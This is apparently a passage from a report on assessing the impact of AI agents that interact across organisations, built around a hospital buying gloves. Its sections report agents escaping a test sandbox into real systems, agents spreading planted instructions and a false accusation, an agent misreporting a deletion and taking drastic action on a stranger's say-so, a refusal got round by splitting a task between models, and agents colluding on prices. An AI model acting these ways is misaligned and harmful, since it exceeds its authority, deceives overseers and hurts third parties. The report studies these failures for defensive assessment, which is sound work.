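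The Forum raises the case of a buyer's agent and a vendor's agent with different spending limits or approval rules. It calls the resulting ambiguity an emerging governance challenge but offers no general way to resolve it. In Microsoft's template, an operator can tick "cascading agent failures" as a relevant risk without stating which outside agents could be part of the cascade.

An operator can use any of these forms if it adds a page on outside connections. For each channel, the page should record who may be at the other end, whether they are a person or an agent, which agreement applies, what each side can commit the other to, and who else depends on the same stock, service or data. In ISO/IEC 42005, the care home would belong under "other relevant interested parties".

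### Drawing the boundary as a graph

Drawing the system as a network makes the gaps in such lists easier to see. Each agent, service, shared file and group of people becomes a point, and an arrow runs from one point to another if the first can affect the second. Reid and colleagues draw multi-agent systems this way. It helps to give shared things, such as a calendar or a warehouse's stock, their own points, because the assessor can then connect other users to them.

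The assessor starts with the agent and adds everything its tools can reach. The next step is to add whoever else reads, changes or draws on those things. Each arrow needs a note of what passes along it and whether singular, federated or no common governance applies to it. Finally, the assessor follows the arrows outwards from each thing the agent can change. One path for the hospital is:

purchasing agent → ordering service → wholesaler's sales agent → glove stock → care home

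The care home is four arrows away, and no message ever passes between it and the hospital.

The system boundary determines what the assessment examines. Drawing it where the operator's control ends leaves out everyone outside the hospital whom the agent could harm, though it is convenient because the operator can answer every question inside it. The wholesaler is unlikely to examine those harms either, because it would see a large order as ordinary business. The World Economic Forum partly avoids this mistake by treating agents that work together in a deployment as a single system, but its profile covers only the operator's own deployment.

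A boundary that is too wide also causes problems. Ten agents form 45 possible pairs and fifty form 1,225, and Reid and colleagues warn that the computation needed to evaluate a multi-agent system can become prohibitive as agents are added. The operator also has to guess about organisations it barely knows, and a change at any of them can make the assessment out of date.

A workable compromise is to follow each path until the agent's effect is too small to matter to anyone further along. If the hospital buys 1 per cent of the wholesaler's gloves, the path can stop at the wholesaler's stock. If it buys 40 per cent, the assessment should also cover the wholesaler's other customers. This rule fails when many buyers use the same agent and order at the same time, because their small effects add up.

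The drawing also needs a date because, as Reid and colleagues note, agents and links may change during deployment. They also note that some agents can add tools or follow references supplied by a counterparty, which extends the actions available to them beyond what anyone approved. The operator can produce a second drawing from the agent's logs and compare it with the first. An arrow that appears only in the second is a reason to reopen the assessment.

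### A test environment that was not closed

An operator can be wrong from the start about what its agent can reach, even if it specialises in AI. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed tests in which its Claude models had to break into practice systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models reached the internet from, or while interacting with, a third party's test environment, then gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Tarre's *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (2026) reports that the models' instructions described the environment as simulated and without internet access. Anthropic blamed misconfiguration.

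A description based on those instructions would have listed nobody outside the test as affected. Anthropic started its review only after OpenAI disclosed a similar escape earlier that month, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic examined 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found the three incidents in six of them, or about one run in 23,500. This low rate is weak evidence that the boundary was secure, because it includes only the runs in which a model entered a real organisation's systems.

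Operators should test any claim that a connection does not exist, especially when it comes from a supplier. IMDA similarly advises testing OpenClaw, the open-source personal agent, before deployment by attempting the actions it should be unable to perform, to check that the restrictions hold.

### Activities that nobody can list

An operator can describe an agent with five tools and a fixed procedure fairly completely. A general-purpose agent can do too many things to list. If it chooses among 20 tools at each of five steps, there are 3.2 million possible sequences, without counting differences in what it might write in each message. When an agent operates a whole computer, readers can learn almost nothing about what it might do from a list of its tools.

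Even identical runs of an agent can turn out differently. This leads to what Reid and colleagues call "risk assessment bottlenecks", in which assessors refuse approval or companies narrow the agent's scope until a conventional assessment fits.

Refusing a request to use an agent prevents its official use, but may not keep it out of the workplace. Reid and colleagues observe that consumers can approve their own use of agents such as OpenClaw without asking a risk department. An employee whose request was refused could do the same at work, and the organisation would then have an agent in use that nobody had described.

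Narrowing an agent is often the better choice, and Reid and colleagues accept that it can deliver much of the value where a task is procedural. But splitting one agent into several may make the whole system harder to describe. IMDA recommends several OpenClaw agents with narrow, clearly defined rules over one "all-powerful" agent. Each is easier to describe, but every split adds points and arrows to the graph, and IMDA counts interaction among agents as a factor that makes failure more likely.

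Reid and colleagues suggest two other possibilities, both still open questions. One is for an agent to submit each plan for approval, so that nobody has to approve everything it might do. This seems workable for a task the agent performs alone. In a negotiation, however, the plan can contain the opening offer but not the counterparty's reply, so the agent might have to come back for approval at every turn.

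The other option is to treat the agent like an apprentice and gather evidence of its fitness over time. Similarly, under the World Economic Forum's profile, an agent's authority expands only after it has met set thresholds. Reid and colleagues caution that the agent would not be accountable in the same way as an employee, because nobody can sanction an AI or hold it answerable as they could a person. The evidence also may not apply to new counterparties. A year of successful purchases from human salespeople is little evidence of how well the hospital's agent would deal with AI sales agents.

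Even when an operator cannot list what an agent will do, it can record what the agent cannot do, such as access certain accounts, visit websites the network blocks or make payments above the bank's limit. These entries are most useful when software outside the model enforces the restrictions. A spending limit that exists only in the agent's instructions does not belong in this record because an agent may bypass or "forget" such instructions, as IMDA warns.

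## How agents that each work as intended can cause harm together

Once an operator has mapped whom its agent can affect, it has to work out what could go wrong along each connection. A fault in its own agent is easier to deal with, because the operator can look for it and fix it. Harm can also arise when every agent does what its operator wants. The hospital's agent gets its gloves, the wholesaler's agent sells its stock, and the care home goes without. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, makes the general point that a system can produce bad results even when each component behaves well.

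*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts such failures by the agents' goals. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as in a market. An operator therefore cannot prevent conflict just by making its agent do what the operator wants, since other operators may want something else.

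The report also describes seven risk factors that can lead to these failures, including network effects, weak security and commitment problems. Some of the mechanisms in the table below depend more on one of these factors than on anyone's goals.

| Mechanism | Failure mode or risk factor | Conditions | Who bears the harm | Early sign for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different meanings for one term | Miscoordination | Two systems use a word or unit differently, and neither spells it out | Both parties, then other customers | Quantities or totals far from the usual |
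| Errors passed along a chain | Miscoordination; network effects | Later agents cannot check the original facts | Whoever the last agent's action affects | An agent's report disagrees with the underlying records |
| Hostile instructions | Multi-agent security | Agents read text that outsiders can edit, and can write to other agents | The operator, its contacts and anyone the messages name | Messages or actions unrelated to the task |
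| Competition for a shared resource | Conflict | Supply is limited and agents decide separately | Buyers who come last or have no agent | Longer waits, repeated attempts, earlier and larger orders |
| Tacit collusion on prices | Collusion | A few patient sellers can watch one another's prices | Buyers | Prices that stay up when costs fall |
| Correlated failure | Network effects | Many agents share a model, tool or data source | Everyone who relies on those agents at the same moment | A sudden change in the agent's behaviour with no local cause |
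| Commitments that nobody can fully undo | Commitment and trust | The counterparty acts before a person reviews the deal | The counterparty and those who depend on it | A growing delay between commitment and review |

### Different meanings at a handoff

Suppose the hospital's stock system counts gloves in boxes, while the wholesaler's catalogue counts them in cartons of ten boxes. The hospital's agent asks for "200 units". The wholesaler's agent finds 200 units in stock, confirms the order and sends an invoice. Each agent handled the request correctly by its own records, but the hospital has bought 2,000 boxes instead of 200, and the wholesaler has none left for the care home. This is miscoordination, because both sides wanted an accurate order.

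Conventional software can make the same mistake, but programmers who connect two systems have to agree on a data format first, and the question of units often comes up then. Agents that write to each other in plain English can close a deal without anyone mentioning units.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public record of live agents dealing with one another. The team used the OpenClaw software to set up six agents, each with memory, access to a chat server and the ability to run commands on its own virtual machine, and encouraged them to open email accounts. Four agents ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, 20 researchers worked with the agents and tried to make them fail. The resulting case studies show that certain failures can happen, but not how often they do.

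In one case, an agent explained to another how it downloaded research papers. Its instructions assumed a browser that the second agent lacked and a connection that the website would accept. The second agent downloaded a 1.9-kilobyte file, far too small to be a paper. It inspected the file and found that the website required proof that the visitor was human, so the two agents worked out another way to get the paper. They recovered because the result was visibly wrong. But a mistaken order for 2,000 boxes instead of 200 looks valid, so the hospital would need to compare it with past orders to notice the error.

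Agents can also disagree about who is speaking. In another test, an agent called Flux mistook its own earlier chat messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code publicly to compare the two. The other agent identified the problem precisely but did not intervene. Flux resolved the confusion after about six minutes.

### Errors along a chain

A long chain of agents can be unreliable even when each agent is usually right. If five agents are each right 95 per cent of the time, and one mistake spoils the result because no later agent corrects it, the chain succeeds only 77 per cent of the time. It would succeed more often if later agents corrected some of the mistakes.

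In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when language models revise one another's answers. They ran 250 chains of two models and 250 chains of three, with questions on ten subjects such as vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each model received the original question and all the earlier answers. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 1 for unsupported claims, with higher scores meaning more of them. In chains of three, the average score fell from 0.42 for the first answer to 0.27 for the last. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, perhaps because the later models removed correct details along with doubtful ones.

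But the improvement may have little to do with the chain. Llama 3's average score matches the average for third place to six decimal places, and GPT-5.3's matches the average for first place. This implies that GPT-5.3 always answered first and Llama 3 always answered third, so a more careful third model could explain the whole fall. The set-up was also easier than trade between companies, because every model could reread the original question, whereas the wholesaler's agent receives the hospital's order but can't see the stock count behind it.

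In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted errors in groups of AI agents. They arranged the agents in six ways, including a line, a debate and a vote, and asked them questions that required facts from several documents. They repeated the tests with three Qwen models of different sizes. When a single agent received false information, the accuracy of the final answer fell by only about 2 to 4 percentage points on average.

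These results suggest that a group of agents can absorb many isolated errors while it is only answering questions. Errors can grow more once agents act on them. If the hospital's system records 20 boxes of gloves when there are 200, its agent may order 180 boxes that nobody needs. The wholesaler's forecasting agent may then treat the order as a sign of rising demand and double its own order from the manufacturer. Supply-chain specialists call this pattern the bullwhip effect, and tests that only count wrong answers don't measure it.

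Errors can also spread between agents through false reports of success. Shapira and colleagues describe an agent, Ash, that claimed to have deleted a confidential email that was still in the mailbox. Ash's owner could check the mailbox and find the email, but another agent might have relied on the report and continued.

Comparing agents' reports with the underlying records is a good way to catch errors early. More elaborate methods exist for finding where an error began. Yu and colleagues' method correctly identified a disabled agent 77 per cent of the time, against 43 per cent for a simpler comparison. But it requires measuring each agent's inputs and outputs, which an operator can normally do only for its own agents.

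### Hostile instructions that spread

A language model receives its operator's instructions and text from outsiders as one stream and cannot reliably tell them apart. Shapira and colleagues therefore regard the vulnerability to planted instructions as structural, and not something ordinary bug fixes will remove. When agents interoperate, planted instructions can also spread from one agent to the next.

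In one case study, a researcher with no authority over the agent Ash proposed that the two of them write a "constitution" for the chat server. Ash stored a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher could still edit the document online. The researcher later added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in special ways. When reminded to check the date, Ash tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. It also removed people from the server because the document now listed them as banned. Without any prompting, it shared the link with another agent and explained what the document was for.

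The harm can reach people who have never dealt with any of the agents. After the two weeks ended, a researcher posed as Ash's owner, made up a serious accusation against a named man and told Ash to spread it. Ash emailed its contacts within minutes. It also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, the social platform for agents, and failed only because its account was suspended.

Other attempts failed. A researcher tried several ways to make an agent broadcast concealed instructions to others, but it always refused. In another case, an agent noticed that a researcher had made similar requests to it and a second agent. It warned the second agent, which then became more cautious. Contact between agents can therefore spread defences as well as attacks, but such warnings can be wrong. After Ash posted an account of how it had handled a researcher's secret, an agent from outside the laboratory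 put Ash on a public list of "arrests" for credential theft.

An operator is most likely to notice an attack when its agent has a narrow job. If an agent that buys gloves starts to email everyone in its address book, something is wrong. A change to any outside document that the agent reads at the start of each session is also worth checking, even if the agent has not yet done anything unusual.

### A harmful task divided between two models

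*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested deliberate misuse, though people often cite it as evidence that safe systems can become dangerous by accident when they interact. In its best-known result, two models together produced code with a security flaw in 43 per cent of attempts, compared with less than 3 per cent for either model alone.

The imagined adversary wanted a working program with a particular flaw hidden in it. Claude 3 Opus could write the program but refused to include the flaw, while Llama 2 70B did not refuse but usually wasn't capable enough. The adversary therefore asked Claude for a secure program, without mentioning the flaw, and then asked Llama to add the flaw. The researchers tried this on 300 combinations of program and flaw.

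The comparison with single models has some caveats. Llama succeeded 2 per cent of the time when asked for the flawed program directly, and 3.3 per cent when it did both steps itself, slightly above the quoted limit. Another weak model, Mistral 7B, succeeded 24 per cent of the time alone and 50 per cent with Claude's help, so the gap depends heavily on the pair. Claude also wrote the test questions, and GPT-4 judged the answers in place of security experts.

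Claude and Llama never contacted each other; the adversary divided the work and carried the code from one to the other. The 43 per cent figure therefore does not measure how often two companies' agents would cause harm unintentionally. The experiment does show that testing two models separately cannot rule out their misuse in combination, because Claude's part of the work was harmless on its own.

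Another party could use an operator's agent to carry out the innocent part of a harmful plan. For example, a stranger's agent might ask a hospital's agent when deliveries arrive, which entrance the drivers use and who signs for them. Each question would be reasonable from a supplier, so the hospital would become suspicious only if it looked at all three together.

### Competition for a shared resource

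Agents can come into conflict without exchanging messages if they draw on the same limited supply. Suppose the wholesaler's glove stock falls lower than usual. The hospital's agent orders early to be safe, which reduces the stock further. Another hospital's agent detects the fall and does the same. Soon the gloves run out, although nobody is using more than before. Each agent has protected its own hospital, but the care home, whose manager orders by phone once a month, can't get any gloves.

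Similar harm could occur in energy markets. Darius and colleagues describe a scenario in which trading agents in an electricity network follow one another's behaviour and make prices unstable. The scenario is hypothetical and has not been tested by experiment, so it can help an assessor identify a risk but not estimate its likelihood.

The resource can also be computing capacity. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher disabled a mail server by sending the agents a little over ten emails, each with an attachment of about 10 megabytes. Another researcher told the agents Ash and Flux to reply to each other's messages, and they kept doing so for at least nine days. The conversation used some 60,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models process), about as much text as a short novel, so the direct cost was small. But because nobody had told the agents when to stop, Flux had set up a scheduled job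 to check for new messages indefinitely. An operator could detect a loop like this by counting messages per completed task.

### The Flash Crash as a precedent

Interacting programs caused large-scale harm well before language-model agents existed. On 6 May 2010, American stock prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint report on this "Flash Crash" that September.

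According to their report, a large investor began to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on an afternoon when traders were already nervous. Its program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then rapidly traded them among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the investor's program sold faster, even though few new buyers had arrived.

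In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders accounted for about half of all trading in these contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. An automatic safeguard then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, and their price began to recover. The disruption had already spread to individual shares, some of which sold for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

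The selling program followed its instructions, and so, as far as the report shows, did the programs that traded with it. However, a British trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty in the United States to market manipulation that included trading on that day. The interaction between the programs illustrates what Hammond and colleagues call destabilising dynamics, in which systems that adapt to one another create dangerous feedback loops. A purchasing agent that orders more whenever the market looks busy could start a similar loop.

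The comparison with the 2010 trading programs is imperfect. Those programs followed fixed numerical rules, whereas agents built on language models interpret messages and may respond differently to the same situation. Most purchases also take hours or days to complete, which gives people more time to step in. But the exchanges could halt trading, cancel the worst trades and give investigators detailed records. Nobody has the power to do all three when the agents of unrelated organisations meet in an open environment.

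### Tacit collusion on prices

Sellers collude tacitly when they keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing to. Each keeps its price high because it expects the others to retaliate if it cuts. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains the logic with a standard economic model in which two sellers set prices repeatedly. If either undercuts the high price, both charge the competitive price from then on.

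Let C be a seller's profit per round while both keep the high price, D its profit in the round in which it undercuts, and N its profit per round under normal competition. Let δ (delta) be the value today of one euro of profit in the next round. Keeping the high price pays better than undercutting if

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N).

For example, if C is €10, D is €15 and N is €6, the seller will keep the high price if it values a euro in the next round at 56 cents or more. Both sellers must meet this condition, so one impatient seller is enough to bring the price down. The arrangement is also weaker if a seller can't observe its rival's prices, because it can't reliably detect undercutting and so can't credibly threaten to respond.

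The researchers then tested these predictions with agents built on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. In each round, an agent learned its own price, sales and profit but not how demand worked. Nobody told the agents to collude. The researchers controlled the agents' patience by prompting them to maximise profit over a longer or shorter period.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
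| Two impatient agents | About 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one impatient agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one with a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

If the hospital would pay €10,000 a year for gloves at competitive prices, the two patient agents' markup would add €2,200. Using models of different sizes hardly reduced the markup, because the larger model tended to lead on price and the smaller one followed. Pairing a language-model agent with a simpler learning algorithm reduced it much more, leaving prices only 2 to 8 per cent above the competitive level.

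The agents' written reasoning included a wish to avoid price wars. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) recounts an earlier experiment by Fish and colleagues which suggests that such reasoning affects prices. They inserted concerns about a price war into an agent's reasoning, reran the market from that point and observed significantly higher prices. They also found that small changes to the prompt could greatly alter the markup.

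The laboratory markets were much simpler than real ones. Keppo and colleagues note that companies' use of language models for pricing is too recent for large-scale public data to exist. They cite a study of older pricing algorithms in which Assad and colleagues found that profit margins rose only when all local competitors had adopted such algorithms. This fits the laboratory finding that similar sellers collude more easily.

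Tacit collusion is easy to omit from an impact assessment because the operator may benefit from it. If the wholesaler's sales agent keeps prices high, the wholesaler's managers will see healthy profits. To detect the collusion, they would have to ask why the price did not fall when their costs did, or search the agent's logs for references to rivals' reactions. The hospital has less information, but it can check whether quotes from different suppliers move together and stay high.

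### Correlated failure

When many organisations use the same agent, the average number of mistakes may stay the same while the worst day brings many more of them. Suppose 40 hospitals each have a purchasing agent that places a badly wrong order on one day in 100. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that ten or more hospitals place bad orders on the same day is less than one in 100 billion. If all the mistakes come from a shared cause, such as a faulty update, then all 40 hospitals place bad orders on the same one day in 100. Each hospital's error rate is 1 per cent in both cases, so no hospital could tell from its own records which case it was in.

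A shared data source can have the same effect. If a price-and-availability service wrongly reports a glove shortage, every agent that relies on it may order at once and cause a real one. The shortage then affects buyers that don't use the service as well.

Results from Yu and colleagues support the concern about shared information. When all the agents in a group received the same false input, the accuracy of the final answer fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, compared with 2 to 4 points when only one agent was misinformed. The largest model started out the most accurate but still lost 21 to 33 points. The loss also depended on how the agents were arranged. With one of the smaller models, accuracy fell from 38 to 8 per cent in a mesh, but only from 34 to 28 per cent in an arrangement with rounds of feedback. The experiments varied how many agents received the false input, so they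 do not show how much mixing models would have helped.

For the same reason, a second agent may be a poor check on the first. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher emailed two agents that shared an owner and a model, claiming to be the owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's chat account. The agents rightly rejected the message, but they checked it by asking the chat account, which an impostor would have controlled. Each then treated the other's agreement as confirmation, and one praised the "good redundancy". An operator that uses one agent to review another's orders should at least give the reviewer a separate source of information.

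### Commitments that nobody can fully undo

An agent's promise becomes harder to withdraw as soon as someone relies on it. Suppose the hospital's agent accepts an offer for 2,000 boxes of gloves at 9:00. By 9:05 the wholesaler's agents have booked a lorry, told the care home that no gloves are left and ordered more from the manufacturer. At 11:00 a clerk at the hospital notices the mistake and cancels the order. The hospital may get all its money back, but the wholesaler has to pay for the lorry, and the care home has already bought gloves elsewhere at a higher price.

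When human salespeople handled orders, there was often time to correct a mistake before the order took effect. When two agents handle them, that delay can disappear without either organisation having decided to remove it. The operator can compare how long its staff take to review a commitment with how quickly the counterparty starts to act on one. If the counterparty usually acts first, staff will mainly discover mistakes after others have been affected.

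A request for confirmation only helps if it goes to the right person. In the incident with the confidential email, Ash had no tool for deleting a single message, so it proposed resetting its whole email set-up. Before going ahead, it asked the researcher who wanted the email gone for confirmation, not Ash's owner. The owner then had to reinstall the email system by hand. Only one agent was involved, but an agent that checks an unusual order with the counterparty's agent would make the same mistake.

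Making every commitment easy to cancel does not fully solve the problem either. Hammond and colleagues also count being unable to make credible commitments as a risk, because it can prevent deals that would benefit both sides. For example, a wholesaler will not reserve scarce gloves for a buyer that can withdraw at any time. Of the seven mechanisms, this one has the least experimental support, and the main reason to take it seriously is how contracts and deliveries already work.

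### Whether interaction harms are still mainly experimental

Most publicly reported incidents with AI agents appear to involve a single agent misusing its own tools. A sceptical operator could conclude that it should focus on its own agent and leave interaction harms to researchers.

The experiments give this view some support. The groups that Yu and colleagues tested absorbed most isolated errors, and collusion among the sellers in Keppo and colleagues' experiment largely disappeared once there were five of them. Shapira and colleagues were looking for failures, and people started most of their agents' actions. They tested for endless conversations because they thought they had already seen one between two agents. The alarmed owner had shut down one of the agents, but it turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages.

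The shortage of reported cases is weak evidence of safety, because agents that rarely interact would cause few accidents even if each interaction were risky. In early 2025 Hammond and colleagues described groups of interacting advanced agents as still relatively rare, and the Gradient Institute's interviews suggest that planned interactions between different companies' agents remained uncommon in mid-2026.

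Interaction harms are also harder to recognise. When an agent deletes its owner's files, the owner knows what happened and which agent did it. But a care home with no gloves sees an ordinary shortage, and a hospital that pays 22 per cent too much sees a market price, so neither has a reason to report an AI incident. Reid and colleagues warn that no single organisation's controls can reach some failures between agents. The evidence of such a failure is also likely to be scattered across several organisations.

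An operator usually can't tell in advance which of the seven mechanisms will occur, but it can check which conditions its agent meets and divide its attention accordingly. Hostile instructions deserve attention wherever an agent reads outsiders' text, since live agents have already acted on them and passed them on. Confused units and runs on scarce stock also happen without AI, so the operator's records of disputed orders and past shortages are useful evidence. Collusion is a serious possibility in a market with three sellers that all use pricing agents, but much less so in one with ten. If the hospital's agent buys from a single human salesperson, a few lines on each mechanism may be enough. A wholesaler whose sales agent accepts orders from any agent on the internet needs to examine most of the mechanisms in detail.

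## What operators cannot find out about the agents and services theirs will meet

An operator can check whether its agent reads outsiders' text or competes for scarce stock. Other conditions depend on facts outside the organisation, such as which model a supplier's agent runs on or how many other buyers use the same software. Other organisations know some of these facts but keep them private. Others are unknown to everyone because the agents have never dealt with one another.

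To forecast the consequences of launching an agent, an operator needs five kinds of fact.

| Fact | Who has it | Why the operator lacks it | What it would cost to get |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the operator's own agent behaves across situations | The operator and the providers, each for the situations they have tested | Providers publish little and cannot test every use | Time for testing, and a contract that gives access to providers' results |
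| What counterparties' agents are built on, told and allowed to do | Each counterparty and its suppliers | Trade secrecy, security, fear of liability; often no contact at all in an open environment | A confidentiality agreement with each counterparty, and new questions whenever an agent changes |
| How many other agents will act alike at the same time | Model providers and platforms, each for its own customers | Customers' privacy, trade secrecy, and no organisation that adds up the parts | An industry-wide count, which no single operator can buy |
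| What happens after a handoff | Each organisation along the chain, for its own part | Separate logs, privacy, and no channel for questions | Shared records with every organisation in the chain |
| How all of this will change | Providers, for the updates they have planned | Updates without notice, and memory that alters behaviour without any update | Agreements on notice, and new tests after each change |

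### How the operator's own agent behaves

The hospital knows more about its own agent than about any other because it writes the instructions, sets the permissions and can read the logs. But it knows little about how the agent would behave in situations that have not come up yet. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, all of which agents weaken. One is that the possible behaviours are orderly enough for a sample to represent them all. If the hospital tests its agent only on 200 routine glove orders, it learns little about what the agent would do when a supplier withdraws an offer halfway through a negotiation.

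The model provider has run many more tests, but not on the hospital's agent. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) explains that testing before release misses what happens when a customer retrains the model, connects it to new tools or builds software around it. *Position* (Goemans, Altman et al., 2026), from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, adds that a model's performance depends strongly on the software around it, and that the developer may not find the best setup before release. So even a frank provider can't tell the hospital everything it needs to know.

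Providers publish much less than they could. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent general-purpose agents as they stood at the end of 2025, with 45 entries for each. The team relied on public information and gave the companies four weeks to correct its findings. It found no information for 227 of the 1,350 entries (17 per cent), including 135 of the 240 entries on safety (56 per cent). Only four of the agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself, as opposed to the model inside it.

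A blank entry in the Index means only that the researchers found no public information. The developer may have run a test and kept the results private, or may never have run one. The Index therefore can't establish that developers are "withholding" evidence of their safety practices, as the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* says they are. An operator can ask for results that exist but would have to pay for a test that nobody has done. The Index also doesn't show what developers tell large customers in confidence, so a hospital with a good contract may learn more than the researchers did.

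The AI Agent Index website rates autonomy from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user only observes. Business agents typically operate at level 1 or 2 during design and at levels 3 to 5 once deployed. The employee who sets up such an agent therefore works with it under close guidance, and may not see how it behaves without that guidance until after deployment.

### What the other side's agent is built on, told and allowed to do

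The wholesaler will not share its sales agent's instructions with the hospital if they include the lowest price the agent may accept. It also has reason to withhold a list of the agent's tools and filters, because the list would help an attacker. Its lawyers may object to warning the hospital in writing about a weakness, since the warning could later serve as evidence that the wholesaler knew of it.

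Even a cooperative wholesaler may not be able to answer everything the hospital asks. If it bought the agent from a software firm, that firm may choose the model and change it from month to month. The wholesaler then has to pass the hospital's question to the software firm, which may need to pass it to the model provider. Neither of those companies has a contract with the hospital.

In an open environment, the hospital may not know whom to ask, or even that the other party is an agent. Staufer and colleagues found that most agents in the Index do not by default tell users or third parties that they are AI. According to the AI Agent Index website, only one of the 30 agents, ChatGPT Agent, cryptographically signs its requests. A website owner therefore has no reliable way to verify which of the other 29 is visiting.

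Reid and colleagues warn that evidence from watching a counterparty's agent builds up only over repeated dealings, and that a hostile counterparty can easily manipulate it. They cite an experiment based on Werewolf, a party game in which players try to identify hidden enemies. AI agents in the deceiving role won 70 per cent of games, although the game is roughly balanced for competent human players. They also point out that an operator can confirm from one example that an agent is able to do something, but can't rule it out from any number of harmless exchanges.

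The same problem affects the services that agents use as tools. Stein (2026) collected 177,436 tools from public MCP servers for *How are AI agents used?*, a UK AI Security Institute study. The share of new servers with signs that an AI system had helped to write the code rose from 6 per cent in January 2025 to 62 per cent in February 2026. Reid and colleagues cite these figures and describe most of the tools concerned as written by coding agents. Stein's claim is weaker, because the study detected AI assistance but did not establish that an AI system had written a whole server alone.

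AI assistance may make questions about a tool harder to answer. A developer who wrote every line can usually explain how the tool handles an unusual request, but one who accepted an AI system's code may never have considered it. If the hospital asks such a developer what happens when a price is missing, it may find that nobody knows. This does not mean that AI assistance makes a tool unsafe, and Stein did not compare the quality of the two groups.

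### How many agents will act alike

The hospital needs to know whether its agent will be one of ten or one of ten thousand ordering gloves on a Monday morning, and how similar those agents are. The Index suggests that many will be closely related, because nearly all of the 30 agents rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models.

Even agents from different companies can make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Some of that agreement is due to chance when a question offers only a few possible answers. Still, the hospital can't assume that two agents from different companies will err independently.

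Several organisations can see part of the population of agents. A model provider can count requests to its own models, and a marketplace can count the agents that trade on it. Chan and colleagues note that a company that runs an AI system may choose not to collect or store what users send it, to respect their privacy. A provider might therefore know that its traffic doubled on Monday without knowing that orders for gloves caused the increase. Buyers could tell one another what they plan to order, but competitors that share such plans may breach competition law.

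Public data gives operators a little information. Stein used download figures for 3,854 MCP servers to estimate which kinds of tools agents use, and the method was part of a trial with Britain's financial authorities to monitor tools that make payments. The figures show broad trends, but they do not show whether anyone used a tool after downloading it, and they leave out the private tools that many companies build for themselves.

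Counting agents can also overstate the number of independent decisions behind them. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook to about 17,000 people, or nearly 90 agents per person. If one owner gives all their agents the same instruction, the agents may behave like a single very large customer.

No operator can assemble this view of the population alone. An organisation may see everything its own agents do and still miss a wider pattern they contribute to, a problem Reid and colleagues call a "population-scale monitoring gap". If a thousand similar orders emptied the warehouse in one day, the hospital's logs would show only its own ordinary order for 200 boxes.

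### What happens after a handoff

After the hospital's agent sends its order, the wholesaler's sales agent might pass it to a stock agent, which asks a haulier's agent for a delivery slot. The hospital sees only the confirmation and, later, the gloves. Chan and colleagues describe a similar limit for tool providers, which see only the part of an agent's activity that concerns their own service. The haulier here knows that someone wants a lorry on Thursday, but not why.

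Each organisation may keep excellent records and still be unable to combine them with the others'. Reid and colleagues call this a broken attribution chain. The hospital might log an order under its purchase number, the wholesaler under a customer account and the haulier under a vehicle. Unless they have agreed on common identifiers, an investigator has to match the entries by time and guesswork. The wholesaler may also have to keep its other customers' details confidential, so it could refuse to tell the hospital that a care home went without gloves.

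Agents can also pass information to each other without sending a message. In mid-2025, four AI agents were organising an event in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. According to Reid and colleagues, one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. When asked to look it up, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed and searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

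One project ran that workspace and could inspect both the chat and the files. If the four agents had belonged to four companies, each company might have seen its own agent open a file and had no reason to doubt its contents. A log of messages between the agents would not have shown the false information spreading, because it spread through the file.

### How these facts change

Even if the hospital obtained all these facts on the day of its assessment, some would soon be out of date. A model provider can replace a model behind the same product name, and a customer may notice only when the agent's behaviour changes. Of the 30 agents in the Index, 24 were released or received major updates to their agent features in 2024 or 2025.

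Richard and colleagues point out that an agent with memory, tested one week, is not the same agent the next, even without an update. The wholesaler could therefore promise in good faith to announce every new version of its sales agent, and the hospital might still find that the agent negotiates differently in June than it did in May.

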